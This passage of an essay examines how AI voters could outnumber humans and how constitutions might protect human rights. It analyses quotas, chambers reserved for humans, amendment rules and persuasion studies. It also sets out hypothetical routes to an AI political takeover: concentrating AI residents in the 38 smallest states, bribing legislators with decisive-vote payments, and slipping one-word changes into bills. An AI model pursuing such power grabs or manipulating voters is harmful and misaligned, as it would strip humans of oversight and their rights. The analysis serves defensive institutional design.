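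Legislators could respond with a threshold, such as treating two AIs as copies if 99 per cent of their weights are the same. The operator would then train its AIs to differ just enough to count as separate voters. The rule would also be hard to apply when nobody was trying to evade it. Two copies that spent a year in different jobs would have different memories and perhaps different views, and it is unclear when they should stop sharing a vote. Human law has never had to decide when two people should stop sharing a vote, because even identical twins have one each.

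A rule based on ancestry would be harder to evade. All AIs descended from the same original model would share one vote, however much they had changed. The operator could still train a new model to imitate an old one's answers, which would produce the same opinions with no inherited weights, but that would cost more than starting a copy. However, if most AIs in the country descended from a handful of models, millions of them would share a handful of votes, and Emma would have almost no say.

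### Weighting votes by dissimilarity

Instead of deciding whether two AIs are copies, officials could measure how similar they are and reduce their votes accordingly. In one simple version, they score the similarity of each pair of voters from 0, for no resemblance, to 1, for exact copies. They add up a voter's similarity to everyone, including itself, and give that voter one divided by the total. If n AIs all resemble one another to degree s and resemble nobody else, together they hold

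n / (1 + (n − 1)s) votes.

A thousand exact copies have one vote between them, and a thousand AIs with a similarity of 0.9 have about 1.1. The operator would therefore gain almost nothing by making cookery and chess versions. Even at a similarity of 0.5, the thousand would have only two votes. The formula improves on vote-sharing, provided officials measure the right kind of similarity.

If officials measure similarity by comparing weights or writing style, an operator can vary both without changing its AIs' politics. With a measured similarity of 0.01, the operator's thousand AIs would hold 91 votes. The operator could also build many families of AIs that scored close to zero against one another.

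Officials could compare political opinions instead, but they would have to know how people intended to vote, which would end the secret ballot. The formula would also give people less voting power the more they agreed with each other. If ten million pensioners wanted the same thing for the same reasons, they would be nearly identical on this measure and would share little more than one vote.

An operator could use the formula against a particular person. If it made 1,000 AIs with a similarity of 0.9 to the retired owner, the weight of her vote would fall from one to about a nine-hundredth. Legislators would have to exempt humans from the formula to prevent this. Humans would then have full votes while AIs had discounted ones, and legislators would need to explain to Emma why the same test did not apply to everyone.

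### Limits on creating voters

As an alternative to changing voting rights, Bostrom and Shulman suggest controlling who can create new minds. They compare the situation to a world in which people could make a baby every few minutes by putting garden waste into a reactor. Governments would soon restrict this, perhaps by issuing a fixed number of permits or by making parents post a bond to cover each child's needs. A bond would protect the welfare budget better than it would protect elections, since a rich operator could afford to post bonds for many copies.

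Permits would give AIs like Emma full votes and still prevent a sudden takeover. But an annual quota would only slow the growth of the AI electorate, whose members may never die. If the number of human voters stays at 260 million and the government permits 2.6 million new AI voters a year, or 1 per cent of the human total, AI voters will equal human voters in number after a hundred years. With a quota of 10 per cent, this will take ten years. To prevent an AI majority permanently, legislators would have to cap the AIs' share of all voters. As that share grew, though, more of those legislators would depend on AI votes for re-election.

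Governments would also have to find unauthorised AIs, which could be running on any sufficiently powerful computer. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would need to monitor privately owned machines. They suggest an AI inspector that could examine everything on a computer, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then erase its memory of the rest. Owners would have to trust whoever built the inspector. Operators could create AIs in a country without a quota and send them across the border as files, so a quota would have to cover AIs arriving from abroad too.

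When inspectors did find illegal copies, the government would have to decide whether they could vote. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a government might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced minds, even if otherwise similar minds had full rights. This seems unfair to the copies, who did not choose how they came into existence. But if they got full votes, operators would have a strong incentive to make more of them illegally.

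### A waiting period

Human citizens wait eighteen years to vote, and legislators could make AIs do the same. In The Boston Globe's *Robots need civil rights too* (2017), Calo similarly wondered whether a robot born with an adult mind would have to wait 35 years to become US president, since the Constitution sets 35 as the minimum age.

A waiting period gives everyone else time to notice that new voters are coming. In the doubling example, humans would have eighteen years' warning of 262 million new voters, but all of them would still get the vote. To limit the total, legislators would need to combine the waiting period with a quota or some other cap.

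The delay might also be shorter than it looks. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run thousands of times faster than human brains. At a thousand times human speed, an AI would experience eighteen years in less than a week, and could argue that it had matured. Legislators could reply that the point of the delay was to protect other voters, and insist on counting calendar years.

Making AIs wait until eighteen to vote would create a different loophole. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to make operators erase old minds frequently and replace them with better ones. If so, few working AIs would reach eighteen. But an operator could register a million cheap AIs now, leave them in storage, and update them with its chosen opinions shortly before they came of age. Human voters stay on the electoral roll however much their opinions change, but officials would have to decide how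 much an AI could change before it counted as a new voter and had to start waiting again.

### A chamber for humans and a chamber for AIs

Legislators could also count human and AI votes separately. Humans would elect one chamber of the legislature and AIs the other, and a bill would need a majority in both. Emma's vote would matter, and adding a billion AIs would not give the AI chamber any more power over the human one. If the AIs tried to repeal the retired owner's pension, the human chamber could block them.

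Copying would still distort elections to the AI chamber, since whichever operator made the most AIs could control it. Legislators might need to make copies share votes or limit the creation of AIs here too, but if those rules failed, the damage would be smaller because the operator would control only half the legislature.

A veto protects people best when they need nothing to change. The owner keeps the title to her house if the chambers deadlock. Her pension is less secure, because legislators must keep raising it as prices rise. If the AI chamber refused every increase while inflation ran at 3 per cent, her payments would lose about 45 per cent of their purchasing power in twenty years. The AIs could then offer to restore the pension in exchange for, say, part of the human veto.

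A separate chamber can lose its power if someone else controls how many members it has, as Britain's House of Lords did in 1911. The government wanted to end the Lords' veto over most legislation, and the king had promised to create several hundred new peers if the Lords resisted. The existing peers gave way before any new ones were created. A chamber reserved for humans could refuse to admit AIs, but it would be secure only if AIs and their allies could not change the constitutional rule that excluded them.

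## Can constitutional amendment rules protect an outnumbered humanity?

Anyone with enough votes can repeal a law that reserves votes or a legislative chamber for humans. Drafters of constitutions deal with this problem by entrenching certain rules. But they are usually guarding against a human majority that might lose the next election, while an AI majority could keep growing and never lose an election.

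### Four kinds of entrenchment

The United States requires supermajorities to amend its Constitution. Under Article V, two-thirds of each house of Congress can propose an amendment, or two-thirds of the state legislatures can require Congress to call a convention to propose one. Three-quarters of the states, now 38 of 50, must then ratify it. This protects the retired owner's right to compensation for her house but not her pension, though a constitution can entrench pensions too. Under Illinois's constitution, public employees' pension benefits "shall not be diminished or impaired", and in 2015 the state's supreme court relied on those words to strike down a law that reduced retirees' annual increases.

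Article 79(3) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, bars any amendment that affects the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which make human dignity inviolable and Germany a democratic and social state. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court derived from these articles a right to the minimum a person needs for a dignified life. Legislators could therefore cut the owner's pension, but no amendment could lawfully leave her destitute. Her house would be less safe, because Article 79(3) does not cover the property rights in Article 14. In 1991 the court upheld an amendment that denied former owners the return of land that authorities in the Soviet occupation zone had seized between 1945 and 1949.

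India's constitution has no unamendable clause, but its Supreme Court found an implied limit on amendments in *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala* (1973). The head of a monastery had challenged laws that restricted how much land it could hold. By seven votes to six, the judges held that Parliament could amend any article but could not destroy the constitution's "basic structure". The court has since treated judicial review and free elections as part of that structure. It did not give property the same protection, and in 1978 Parliament removed it from the list of fundamental rights.

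Bosnia and Herzegovina gives each of its three main ethnic groups a veto. Its constitution, part of the 1995 peace agreement, created a House of Peoples with five Bosniak, five Croat and five Serb delegates. If most of one group's delegates declare that a proposal would destroy a vital interest of their people, the proposal needs a majority of each group's delegates to pass. Bosniaks outnumbered Croats by about three to one in the 2013 census, but the two groups have the same veto. Belgium requires majorities among both its Dutch-speaking and French-speaking legislators for certain laws, including changes to its language borders.

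### What a supermajority buys

Suppose H humans all vote to keep a right and A AIs all vote to remove it. If removal needs a share q of the votes, the AIs win once A/(A + H) reaches q, which takes q/(1 − q) AIs for each human. If the number of AIs keeps doubling, it grows from one per human to that threshold in log₂(q/(1 − q)) doublings.

The last column below shows how long the AIs would need if a government instead admitted a fixed 26 million AI voters a year, starting from none, in a country with 260 million human voters.

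| Threshold | AI voters per human voter | Doublings after parity | Years with a fixed quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Three-quarters | 3 | 1.6 | 30 |
| 90% | 9 | 3.2 | 90 |
| 99% | 99 | 6.6 | 990 |

If AIs doubled every month, a three-quarters rule would delay them by about seven weeks, and even a 99 per cent rule would hold for less than seven months. With a fixed quota of new AI voters, the same rules would hold for decades or centuries. Supermajority rules are therefore useful mainly in combination with limits on creating voters. For example, if legislators capped AIs at half of all voters, AIs could not reach a two-thirds majority without human support.

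Some humans would probably support the AIs, so the AIs would need fewer voters of their own. If a quarter of human voters wanted to remove the right, the AIs would need two voters per human, instead of three, to reach three-quarters of the vote.

Disagreement among AIs has a much larger effect. If a quarter of the AIs always voted with the humans, the other AIs could never reach three-quarters of the vote, however many of them there were. With a 99 per cent rule, one AI in a hundred voting with the humans would be enough. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds that want to uphold protections for humans and would build their successors to want the same, but humans would need far fewer allies than that to block an amendment.

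Copies are unlikely to supply this disagreement, because they would tend to vote alike. If one company supplied the loyal quarter, it could also retrain them all, and the right that depended on their loyalty would lose its protection. In an essay excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI and Constitutions, from My Hoover Institution Colleague Andy Hall* (2026), the political economist Andy Hall similarly observes that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document it calls Claude's constitution, and could rewrite it tomorrow.

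### Counting AIs under Article V

Ratifying an amendment under Article V takes 38 states, whatever their populations, so where the AIs live matters as much as how many there are. Wyoming, the least populous state, had 588,753 residents in July 2025 (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026), so 588,754 AIs would outnumber them. According to Census estimates in the Maryland Department of Planning's *Annual Population Estimates for the United States, Regions and States*, the 38 least populous states have about 138 million people, 40 per cent of the national population. If AIs could vote and an operator could choose where they lived, slightly more than 138 million of them could form a majority in each of those states.

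| What the AIs would control | AI residents needed |
|---|---|
| 13 smallest states, enough to block any amendment | 15 million |
| 26 smallest states, enough for a Senate majority | 60 million |
| 38 smallest states, enough to ratify | 138 million |
| 38 states and two-thirds of the House, if the census counts AIs | 171 million |
| 38 states and two-thirds of the House, if it does not | 227 million |
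| A simple majority of all residents | 341 million |
| Three-quarters of all residents | 1.02 billion |

Article V protects humans less than a simple national majority vote would if AIs can choose their state. In the example where 1,000 AIs double every month, they could outnumber human voters in the 38 smallest states in month 17, a month before they did so nationally. They might ratify an amendment sooner, because a state legislature can ratify with a majority in each chamber, and AIs could win those majorities by outnumbering humans in just over half of the districts. If the districts had roughly equal human populations, about 70 million well-placed AIs might be enough.

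The same rule could stop humans from protecting themselves. Antonin Scalia, then a US Supreme Court justice, calculated that less than 2 per cent of the population could prevent an amendment, according to Law & Liberty's *Scalia and Ginsburg on Constitutional Amendments*. If AIs held just 13 small states, they could block an amendment that reserved the vote for humans. In the doubling example, they would have enough voters to do this in month 14, when they were about 6 per cent of the electorate. Humans would need to pass such an amendment before the AI electorate looked threatening.

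Congress provides some protection, because senators serve staggered six-year terms and House seats are apportioned by population. The 38 smallest states have only 178 of the 435 House seats, and proposing an amendment takes 290. To win that many, AIs would need majorities in districts containing two-thirds of the human population, about 227 million people.

If the census counted AIs, their states would gain House seats and they would need only 171 million. The Fourteenth Amendment requires apportionment by "the whole number of persons in each State", so counting them could depend on whether a court had already recognised AIs as persons. Either way, 34 state legislatures could avoid a House vote on the amendment itself by demanding a convention. No state has ever ratified an amendment proposed that way, and Scalia said he would not want a convention because nobody knows what would come out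 of it.

Residence rules could slow the AIs down more than the House could. An operator could move enough AIs to Wyoming to outnumber its residents in an afternoon if AIs lived wherever they were registered. If they lived where their hardware was, the operator would first have to build data centres in 38 states, the number needed to ratify an amendment, and residents would notice. A billion AIs in Virginia, which already has an enormous cluster of data centres, would control only one state's ratification vote. But if the census counted them, Virginia would also have about three-quarters of the seats in the House.

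The simplest defence is still to let only humans vote. But the Constitution leaves most decisions about who can vote to the states, and anyone who can vote for the larger chamber of a state's legislature can also vote for Congress. A few states that wanted the jobs or tax revenue from AI companies could therefore let AIs vote in national elections without the other states' consent.

### Ways around entrenchment

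Opponents of an entrenched right can start by changing the rule that entrenches it. In Hungary's 2010 election, the Fidesz party won about 53 per cent of the vote and just over two-thirds of the seats. Ordinary constitutional amendments needed the votes of two-thirds of legislators, but four-fifths had to agree on the procedure for writing a new constitution. Fidesz used its two-thirds majority to repeal the four-fifths rule, then adopted a new constitution in 2011. A bare majority of voters was enough because the electoral system gave the largest party a larger share of seats than of votes. An AI party could benefit from a similar system, and would then need far fewer than two AI voters per human to win two-thirds of the seats.

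The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross thought that using an amendment rule to replace itself raised a logical problem. Suppose Denmark follows the amendment procedure in Section 88 of its constitution to replace Section 88 with an easier one. The new rule gets its authority from the old one but contradicts it, and a valid argument cannot have a conclusion that contradicts one of its premises. In *On Self-Reference and a Puzzle in Constitutional Law* (1969), Ross concluded that lawyers must be assuming an unwritten rule that nobody can amend: obey the authority set up by Section 88 until it names a successor, and then obey the successor. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart saw no contradiction, because the old and new rules apply at different times.

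Neither answer would protect the retired owner, because both let AIs adopt an easier rule once they have satisfied the harder one. Denmark has already made such a change. A proposed constitution failed in 1939 because only 44.5 per cent of the electorate voted for it, and 45 per cent was required. The constitution that passed in 1953 lowered the requirement to 40 per cent.

Drafters can close this loophole by making the amendment rule as hard to change as the right it protects. South Africa's constitution requires three-quarters of the National Assembly and six of the nine provinces to approve any change to its founding values or to that requirement itself. Article V of the US Constitution protects each state's equal vote in the Senate unless the state consents to lose it, but the text doesn't expressly prevent an amendment from removing that protection first. In *America's Amoral Constitution*,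 Richard Albert, a scholar of constitutional amendment, argues that no rule in the US Constitution is unamendable.

AIs with enough power could also replace the whole constitution. The first American constitution, the Articles of Confederation, required every state to agree to an amendment. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* notes that the states never amended it. In 1787, delegates who had met to revise the Articles instead wrote a new constitution that would take effect once nine of the thirteen states ratified it. Rhode Island, which had blocked an earlier amendment, refused to attend and joined only in 1790. The unanimity rule had protected Rhode Island until the other states stopped using the amendment procedure.

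Yaniv Roznai's *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017) distinguishes the people's power to found a constitution from the power to amend it, which the people delegate to legislators and other officials. It argues that officials may not use this delegated power to destroy the constitution it came from. This gives courts a good reason to reject an amendment that stripped humans of their basic rights, but much less reason to resist a new constitution adopted by the people themselves. If AIs were citizens, they could claim to be most of the people. Under Article 146, Germany's Basic Law ceases to apply when the German people freely adopt another constitution.

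Constitutions are often replaced. In The Sun's *Made to Be Broken*, Albert gives their average life as nineteen years worldwide and 43 years in democracies. He also describes the constitution John Locke drafted for the colony of Carolina in 1669. It was supposed to last forever, but the colony's owners issued a revised version the next year.

If a democracy replaces its constitution every 43 years on average, and is equally likely to do so in any year, the constitution has about a 63 per cent chance of lasting through a twenty-year retirement. Many replacements keep the old rights, so a retiree may keep her house even if the constitution is replaced. But Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and expropriations came at the speed of digital minds, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them in one lifetime. If replacements were ten times as frequent, the constitution's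 chance of lasting the same twenty years would fall to about 1 per cent.

A majority could change who holds an entrenched right without changing the right itself. A clause that protects "persons" would cover any AI that became one, so the retired owner might have to share a fixed budget with a billion new claimants. If the clause protects "humans", the majority could try to define emulations as human, or to exclude people whose bodies contain too much machinery. For federal statutes, Congress has defined "human being" to include every infant of the species *Homo sapiens* born alive, and an ordinary majority could revise that definition. The revision would not bind judges interpreting the Constitution, but they could reach a similar result themselves. *The Puzzles and Possibilities of Article V* notes that many scholars emphasise that supreme law can change without formal amendment. Drafters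 should therefore define "human" in the entrenched clause.

Finally, a majority could choose the judges. Soon after the *Kesavananda* decision, India's government passed over three judges who had ruled against it and made A. N. Ray, who had ruled for it, chief justice. The doctrine survived, and in 2015 the Supreme Court used it to strike down an amendment that would have given politicians a larger role in appointing judges. In 2024, Germany wrote its constitutional court's size and its judges' twelve-year terms into the Basic Law, but the rule that two-thirds of legislators must elect each judge remained in an ordinary statute. In the US, the president nominates Supreme Court justices and a simple majority of the Senate confirms them. With 60 million residents in the right states, AIs could win a Senate majority over three elections and refuse every nominee they disliked. This would take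 fewer than half as many voters as ratifying an amendment.

### Do amendment rules matter?

The legal scholars Tom Ginsburg and James Melton doubt that formal amendment rules have much effect, even among humans. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), they found that a country's "amendment culture", its shared attitudes to amendment whatever the issue, was a better predictor of how often it changed its constitution than its amendment rule was. They couldn't measure these attitudes directly, so they used the rate at which the country had amended its previous constitution. Higher voting thresholds were even associated with slightly more amendments.

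The political scientist George Tsebelis disputes this in *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments*. He found that most of the democracies he examined kept the same amendment rules when they replaced their constitutions. A low amendment rate under both constitutions might therefore reflect their shared rules rather than a culture. He also ran a simulation in which a rule had a true effect of 0.8. When he included the previous amendment rate among the explanations, as Ginsburg and Melton had done, the rule's effect appeared to be 0.1.

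Tsebelis's criticism is persuasive, but neither side's view is reassuring for humans. If Ginsburg and Melton are right, humans have been relying partly on habits of restraint that an AI electorate might not share. Tsebelis argues that amendments become easier when those who must approve them want similar things. Copies of one model could hold the presidency, both houses of Congress and 38 state legislatures, and if they all wanted the same thing, the separate approvals might in practice amount to a single decision.

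Delay could also work against humans if the number of AI voters were growing. Greece holds a general election between the two parliamentary stages of an amendment, which should in theory let voters reconsider. Contiades and Fotiadou (2016), in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, report that Greeks usually vote on other issues, so the election lengthens the process without changing many minds. If the number of AI voters doubled every month, a year between stages would leave about 4,000 times as many of them.

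### A veto reserved for humans

Humans could protect their rights with a group veto like Bosnia's instead of relying on a supermajority requirement. The constitution would list certain rights, such as a homeowner's title to her house and a pension that rises automatically with prices. Changing the list, the definition of a human or the veto itself would require a majority among human voters, counted separately, however many AIs there were.

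This is the strongest of the designs, and it is fairer to AIs than denying them the vote, because Emma, the emulation with a normal adult's abilities, could still vote on everything else. Shulman and Bostrom think that preserving human property rights and some social privileges could be defensible as a practical compromise, and compare it to protecting minorities whose support is expensive, such as the elderly and disabled. But reserving power for named groups can also exclude everyone else, as it did in Bosnia. In 2009, in a case brought by a Roma man and a Jewish man, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Bosnia had discriminated by barring people outside the three main groups from the House of Peoples and the presidency.

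If drafters reserved seats for human delegates, they would also have to let only humans vote for them. Bosnia reserves one of the three seats in its presidency for a Croat, but Bosniaks and Croats in one half of the country can vote in either the Bosniak or the Croat contest. Željko Komšić won the Croat seat four times between 2006 and 2022, and the main Croat party complained that he had won with Bosniak votes. If AIs could vote for human delegates, they could choose humans who agreed with them.

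Even if only humans could veto constitutional amendments, AIs could lawfully remove that veto by persuading or paying enough humans to give it up.

### Persuading the veto-holders

AIs already persuade better than skilled humans, at least in written conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In one, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The control was a neutral chat with an AI about something else.

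Ordinary people shifted opinion by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted it by 8.3 points after choosing the issues and doing about eight hours of paid research. AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

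After eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, the debaters still lost by about 4 points. But when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI to human typing speed and limited it to human-length messages, it only tied with the coached debaters. The AI's advantage seems to come from volume, because it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed, compared with 12 when slowed. People were largely unable to tell which claims were false, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. If a country could enforce limits on the length and speed of AI messages during a campaign about the veto, it might remove much of the AI's advantage.

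AI can also change what people do. In the last experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) likewise found sizeable effects on political behaviour.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, most of the effect on their opinions had faded. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

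AI persuasion also depends on people taking part in the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted support for the policy by about 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation shifted it by 21. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

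Recent elections support some of that caution. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. Advertisers spent more than $187 million on AI-generated ads before the American midterm elections in November, mostly for Republicans, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. The Democrats still won easily. But these ads were mostly one-way, and many looked absurd, so they are weak evidence about how well AIs persuade people in conversation.

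Campaigns have also begun to try AI conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one Democratic firm sent more than 3 million texts and had about 35,000 such conversations, or just over one for every hundred texts.

Suppose 60 per cent of 260 million human voters want to keep their veto, and one open conversation shifts opinion by 21 points. AIs would need to have such conversations with about 124 million people, almost half of the voters, to bring support down to 50 per cent. At the firm's response rate, this would take more than 10 billion texts, or about 40 per voter. AIs could easily send that many, but most people who ignored the first text would probably ignore the fortieth. People may also hold firmer views about their own legal protection than about an economic policy.

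This obstacle would shrink if AIs had become people's doctors, colleagues and companions. An AI companion's owner would already be talking to it and might ask how to vote, so it would not need to text a stranger. Humans could look for an AI to argue the other side, but might not find one if nearly all AIs wanted the veto gone. Teaching people about AI persuasion may help a little, as *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, also from 2026, found that brief instruction offered some protection.

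A more useful safeguard might be to require humans to approve a constitutional change twice, a year apart. With a single vote, AIs would need to win only once and could hold the vote while their arguments were fresh. By a second vote a year later, much of the effect of any one conversation on people's opinions would have faded. The delay would not give AIs more votes, because only humans would be voting. AIs would have to keep campaigning all year, and people would have time to check their claims.

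### Paying the veto-holders

AIs that produced most of the country's wealth could offer humans money to give up their veto. Paying 130 million people 10,000 dollars each would cost 1.3 trillion dollars, which a vastly larger economy could easily afford. Most countries ban vote-buying, but politicians can legally promise benefits to everyone if a measure passes. A poor pensioner might reasonably prefer a large sum now to a veto she doubted would protect her for long.

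Bribing a small human chamber could be much cheaper. Ernesto Dal Bó's *Bribing Voters* (2007) shows how someone can buy a committee's decision for almost nothing by offering members more if their votes are decisive. Suppose a chamber has 100 human members, and each would lose 1 million dollars if the chamber lost its veto. The AIs promise 100 dollars to each member who votes to abolish the veto, or 1.1 million dollars if that member's vote decides the result.

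A member who expects to cast the deciding vote gains 100,000 dollars overall by voting for abolition. A member who expects not to be decisive cannot change the result, so is better off taking the 100 dollars. Each member therefore does better by voting to abolish the veto, whatever the others do. But if they all vote that way, no single vote is decisive, and the AIs pay only 10,000 dollars to take away something worth 100 million dollars to the members.

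The scheme works only if members care mainly about their own losses, trust the promise and cannot organise a refusal, and if the AIs can see how each member voted. A secret ballot would defeat this version, but legislators normally vote in public so that voters can hold them accountable. A secret referendum of all human voters is therefore safer than a vote in a small chamber.

Legislators can be persuaded to abolish their own institution, as happened in Ireland. In 1799 the Irish House of Commons rejected a union with Great Britain that would have abolished the Irish parliament. The government then handed out peerages and offices, and promised 15,000 pounds in compensation for each borough that lost its seats. In 1800 the same parliament approved the union, giving up its power to reverse the decision. Historians disagree about how much the rewards mattered compared with fear of another rebellion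 and hopes of Catholic emancipation.

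## Would human rights survive if AIs drafted and judged the law?

If an AI majority wanted the retired owner's land, AI legislators and judges could make the Fifth Amendment's promise of compensation worthless to her without amending it. Legislators decide how heavily to tax her property, and judges decide what counts as taking it. The majority therefore would not have to persuade or pay humans to give up a constitutional veto.

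### Emptying a right by ordinary law

Suppose her house is worth 300,000 dollars and her pension is 24,000 dollars a year. The legislature imposes a levy of 20,000 dollars a year on every parcel of land to pay for new power lines. The levy is the same for all owners. A large data centre might earn that much in an hour, but she would have only 4,000 dollars a year left to live on. Selling would not help much. At 5 per cent interest, paying 20,000 dollars a year forever costs the same as paying 400,000 dollars today, which is more than the house is worth to anyone who wants to live in it. A data centre company might want the land, but it could wait for the county to seize the house for unpaid tax, then bid for it.

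American courts do not normally treat a tax as a taking. In *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), a county had sold an elderly woman's flat for $40,000 to recover a tax debt of about $15,000, and kept the difference. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that she was entitled to the surplus, but it accepted that the county could tax her home and sell it to recover the debt.

California's voters closed part of this route in 1978 by capping property tax in the state constitution at 1 per cent of a property's assessed value. The cap does not cover a flat charge per parcel, because that is not a tax on value, and local governments can generally impose one if two-thirds of voters agree.

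Even if the owner could afford the levy, the legislature could narrow the meaning of "taking". Suppose a new statute defines it as the loss of title or of all the property's value. A data centre next door gets a permit to run its cooling fans day and night, and her house loses 80 per cent of its value. She still has title to a house worth 60,000 dollars, so the state owes her nothing. Existing law is not far from this. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Supreme Court let Los Angeles ban a brickyard without compensation, although the owner said the ban had cut the value of his land from 800,000 dollars to 60,000. Legislators cannot override the judges' reading of the Constitution by defining its words in a statute, so the narrower definition would hold only if the judges accepted it.

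Both laws might include an exemption for hardship. To claim it, she must answer the assessor's valuation point by point within 72 hours. The valuation is 3,000 pages long, about 1.2 million words, and at 250 words a minute she would need 80 hours to read it. An AI could reply in minutes, so an AI that drafted the rule might not notice the problem. Courts can be strict about deadlines. In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), a judge had mistakenly given a prisoner 17 days to appeal when the statute allowed 14. He filed on the sixteenth day, and the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that he was too late.

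Finally, the owner sues, and the court defers on every point. It accepts the legislature's view of what power lines cost, its clarification of a disputed word, and the assessor's choice of procedure. Each ruling would have respectable precedents, including *Kelo*. Since 2024, US judges no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, but they still rarely second-guess a legislature about taxes.

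None of this requires a supermajority, and the assessor might adopt the filing rule without any vote. It does not require hostility either. A drafting model told to fund the power grid as simply as possible could propose the levy without accounting for retired people.

### What AI drafts today

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would use AI to help write new laws and review and amend existing ones. A new Regulatory Intelligence Office would link the country's laws to court rulings and public services, so that the system could track each law's effects and suggest changes. The government expected this to make lawmaking 70 per cent faster. It later said a national AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member in January 2026.

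Porto Alegre, in Brazil, had already passed an AI-written law in 2023. The security expert Bruce Schneier recounts in *How AI Will Change Democracy* that a councillor asked ChatGPT for a bill about water meters and submitted it without telling his colleagues that ChatGPT had written it, and that they passed it unchanged.

The US Department of Transportation was planning to use AI to draft regulations, according to a January 2026 ProPublica investigation that Kolt cites. The department's top lawyer reportedly told staff that the rules only had to be "good enough". AI also helps officials repeal rules. In 2025 the housing department reportedly used a tool from Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency to make decisions on 1,083 sections of its regulations in under two weeks.

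In all of these cases, humans kept the authority to enact law. The UAE's rulers still issue its laws. An American agency must usually publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer the important ones before an official signs it, and a court can then strike the rule down if it is arbitrary. Albania's prime minister named an AI system minister for public procurement in September 2025, but even then, Albania made him responsible for it.

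This separation protects people only if the humans notice what they are approving. Schneier calls the smallest change to a law that matters to somebody "micro-legislation". It may be one word or punctuation mark, and he expects AIs to be good at slipping such changes into larger bills. If the drafter of the new definition of "taking" changed "title or all value" to "title and all value", a county could take the owner's title without paying, as long as it left her something of value, such as a one-year lease. Legislators skimming a thousand-page bill could easily miss the change. A second AI might catch it, and would be a better check if it came from a different developer than the first.

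AIs also help draft rules for AIs. Kolt points out that Anthropic lists several Claude models as contributors to Claude's constitution, and says they often wrote the first draft of a passage. Anthropic's staff decided what to keep. Kolt worries that AIs with more influence over the drafting of public law might, for example, relax cryptocurrency regulations that stood in the way of their own transactions.

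### Laws that change too fast or that nobody can follow

Kolt sees two dangers in AI lawmaking that would remain even if humans approved every text. AIs could produce new rules so quickly that people would not know what the law was. If the rules on hardship changed every week and the retired owner needed ten days to prepare a claim, every claim would be out of date before she filed it. AIs might also reason in ways that humans cannot follow, so that nobody could tell from a judgment what the law required. Kolt draws on the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who counted stability and clarity among the things a system of rules needs to be law at all.

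Legislators could deal with the speed fairly easily. In most cases, US agencies already have to wait at least 30 days after publishing a rule before putting it into effect. A legislature could go further and let the hardship rules change only once a year, on a fixed date.

Rules that humans cannot understand are harder to prevent, because people may have good reasons to want them. Schneier imagines an AI trained on enough traffic footage to recognise reckless driving better than any police officer, but unable to explain its criteria. Legislators could define reckless driving as whatever the AI identifies, which might save many lives. If they defined a fair property valuation in the same way, an owner could still prove that the AI had valued the wrong house, but she could hardly argue that its valuation of her own house was unfair.

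Most people already cannot follow their country's tax code. An AI could explain a tax to a taxpayer in plain language, at any hour, and probably more cheaply than a human lawyer could. Today, the taxpayer can check that explanation with a lawyer or an accountant. If the law became too complicated for any human expert, the taxpayer could check it only by asking another AI, which might share the first one's mistakes.

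### Requiring human participation

Governments would be tempted to remove humans from lawmaking because humans are slow. A country that kept them might have worse regulations than its neighbours, or get them later. Nicholas Caputo argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (released in May 2026 but mostly written in 2024) that the law will be a key way to protect human participation from this competition. If AIs become better than people at running regulatory programmes or distributing welfare benefits, Caputo expects societies to have to choose how much effectiveness to give up to keep humans involved.

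Caputo does not specify which decisions to reserve for humans. One possibility is to require human legislators to read every bill before they vote on it. If a careful reader can read 100 pages a day on 200 days a year, the legislature could pass at most 20,000 pages of law a year, however quickly AIs drafted them. This would limit both the speed and the complexity of the law. Requiring only a human vote would do much less, since Porto Alegre's councillors voted for an ordinance without knowing that ChatGPT had written it.

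A legislature could repeal a reading requirement like any other statute, so its supporters would have to entrench it, with all the weaknesses of amendment rules. The requirement would also be hard to enforce. Legislators already vote on long bills they have not read, and a court would struggle to establish whether they had read one.

Caputo also proposes that AIs could attend public meetings for people who lack the time. The retired owner's AI might object to the data centre at a planning hearing, or answer the 3,000-page valuation before the deadline. This would help her within the existing system, but would also make it easier for officials to write procedures that no human could manage alone. Caputo doubts that people should accept AI participation as a full replacement for their own, even if the AIs were loyal to them.

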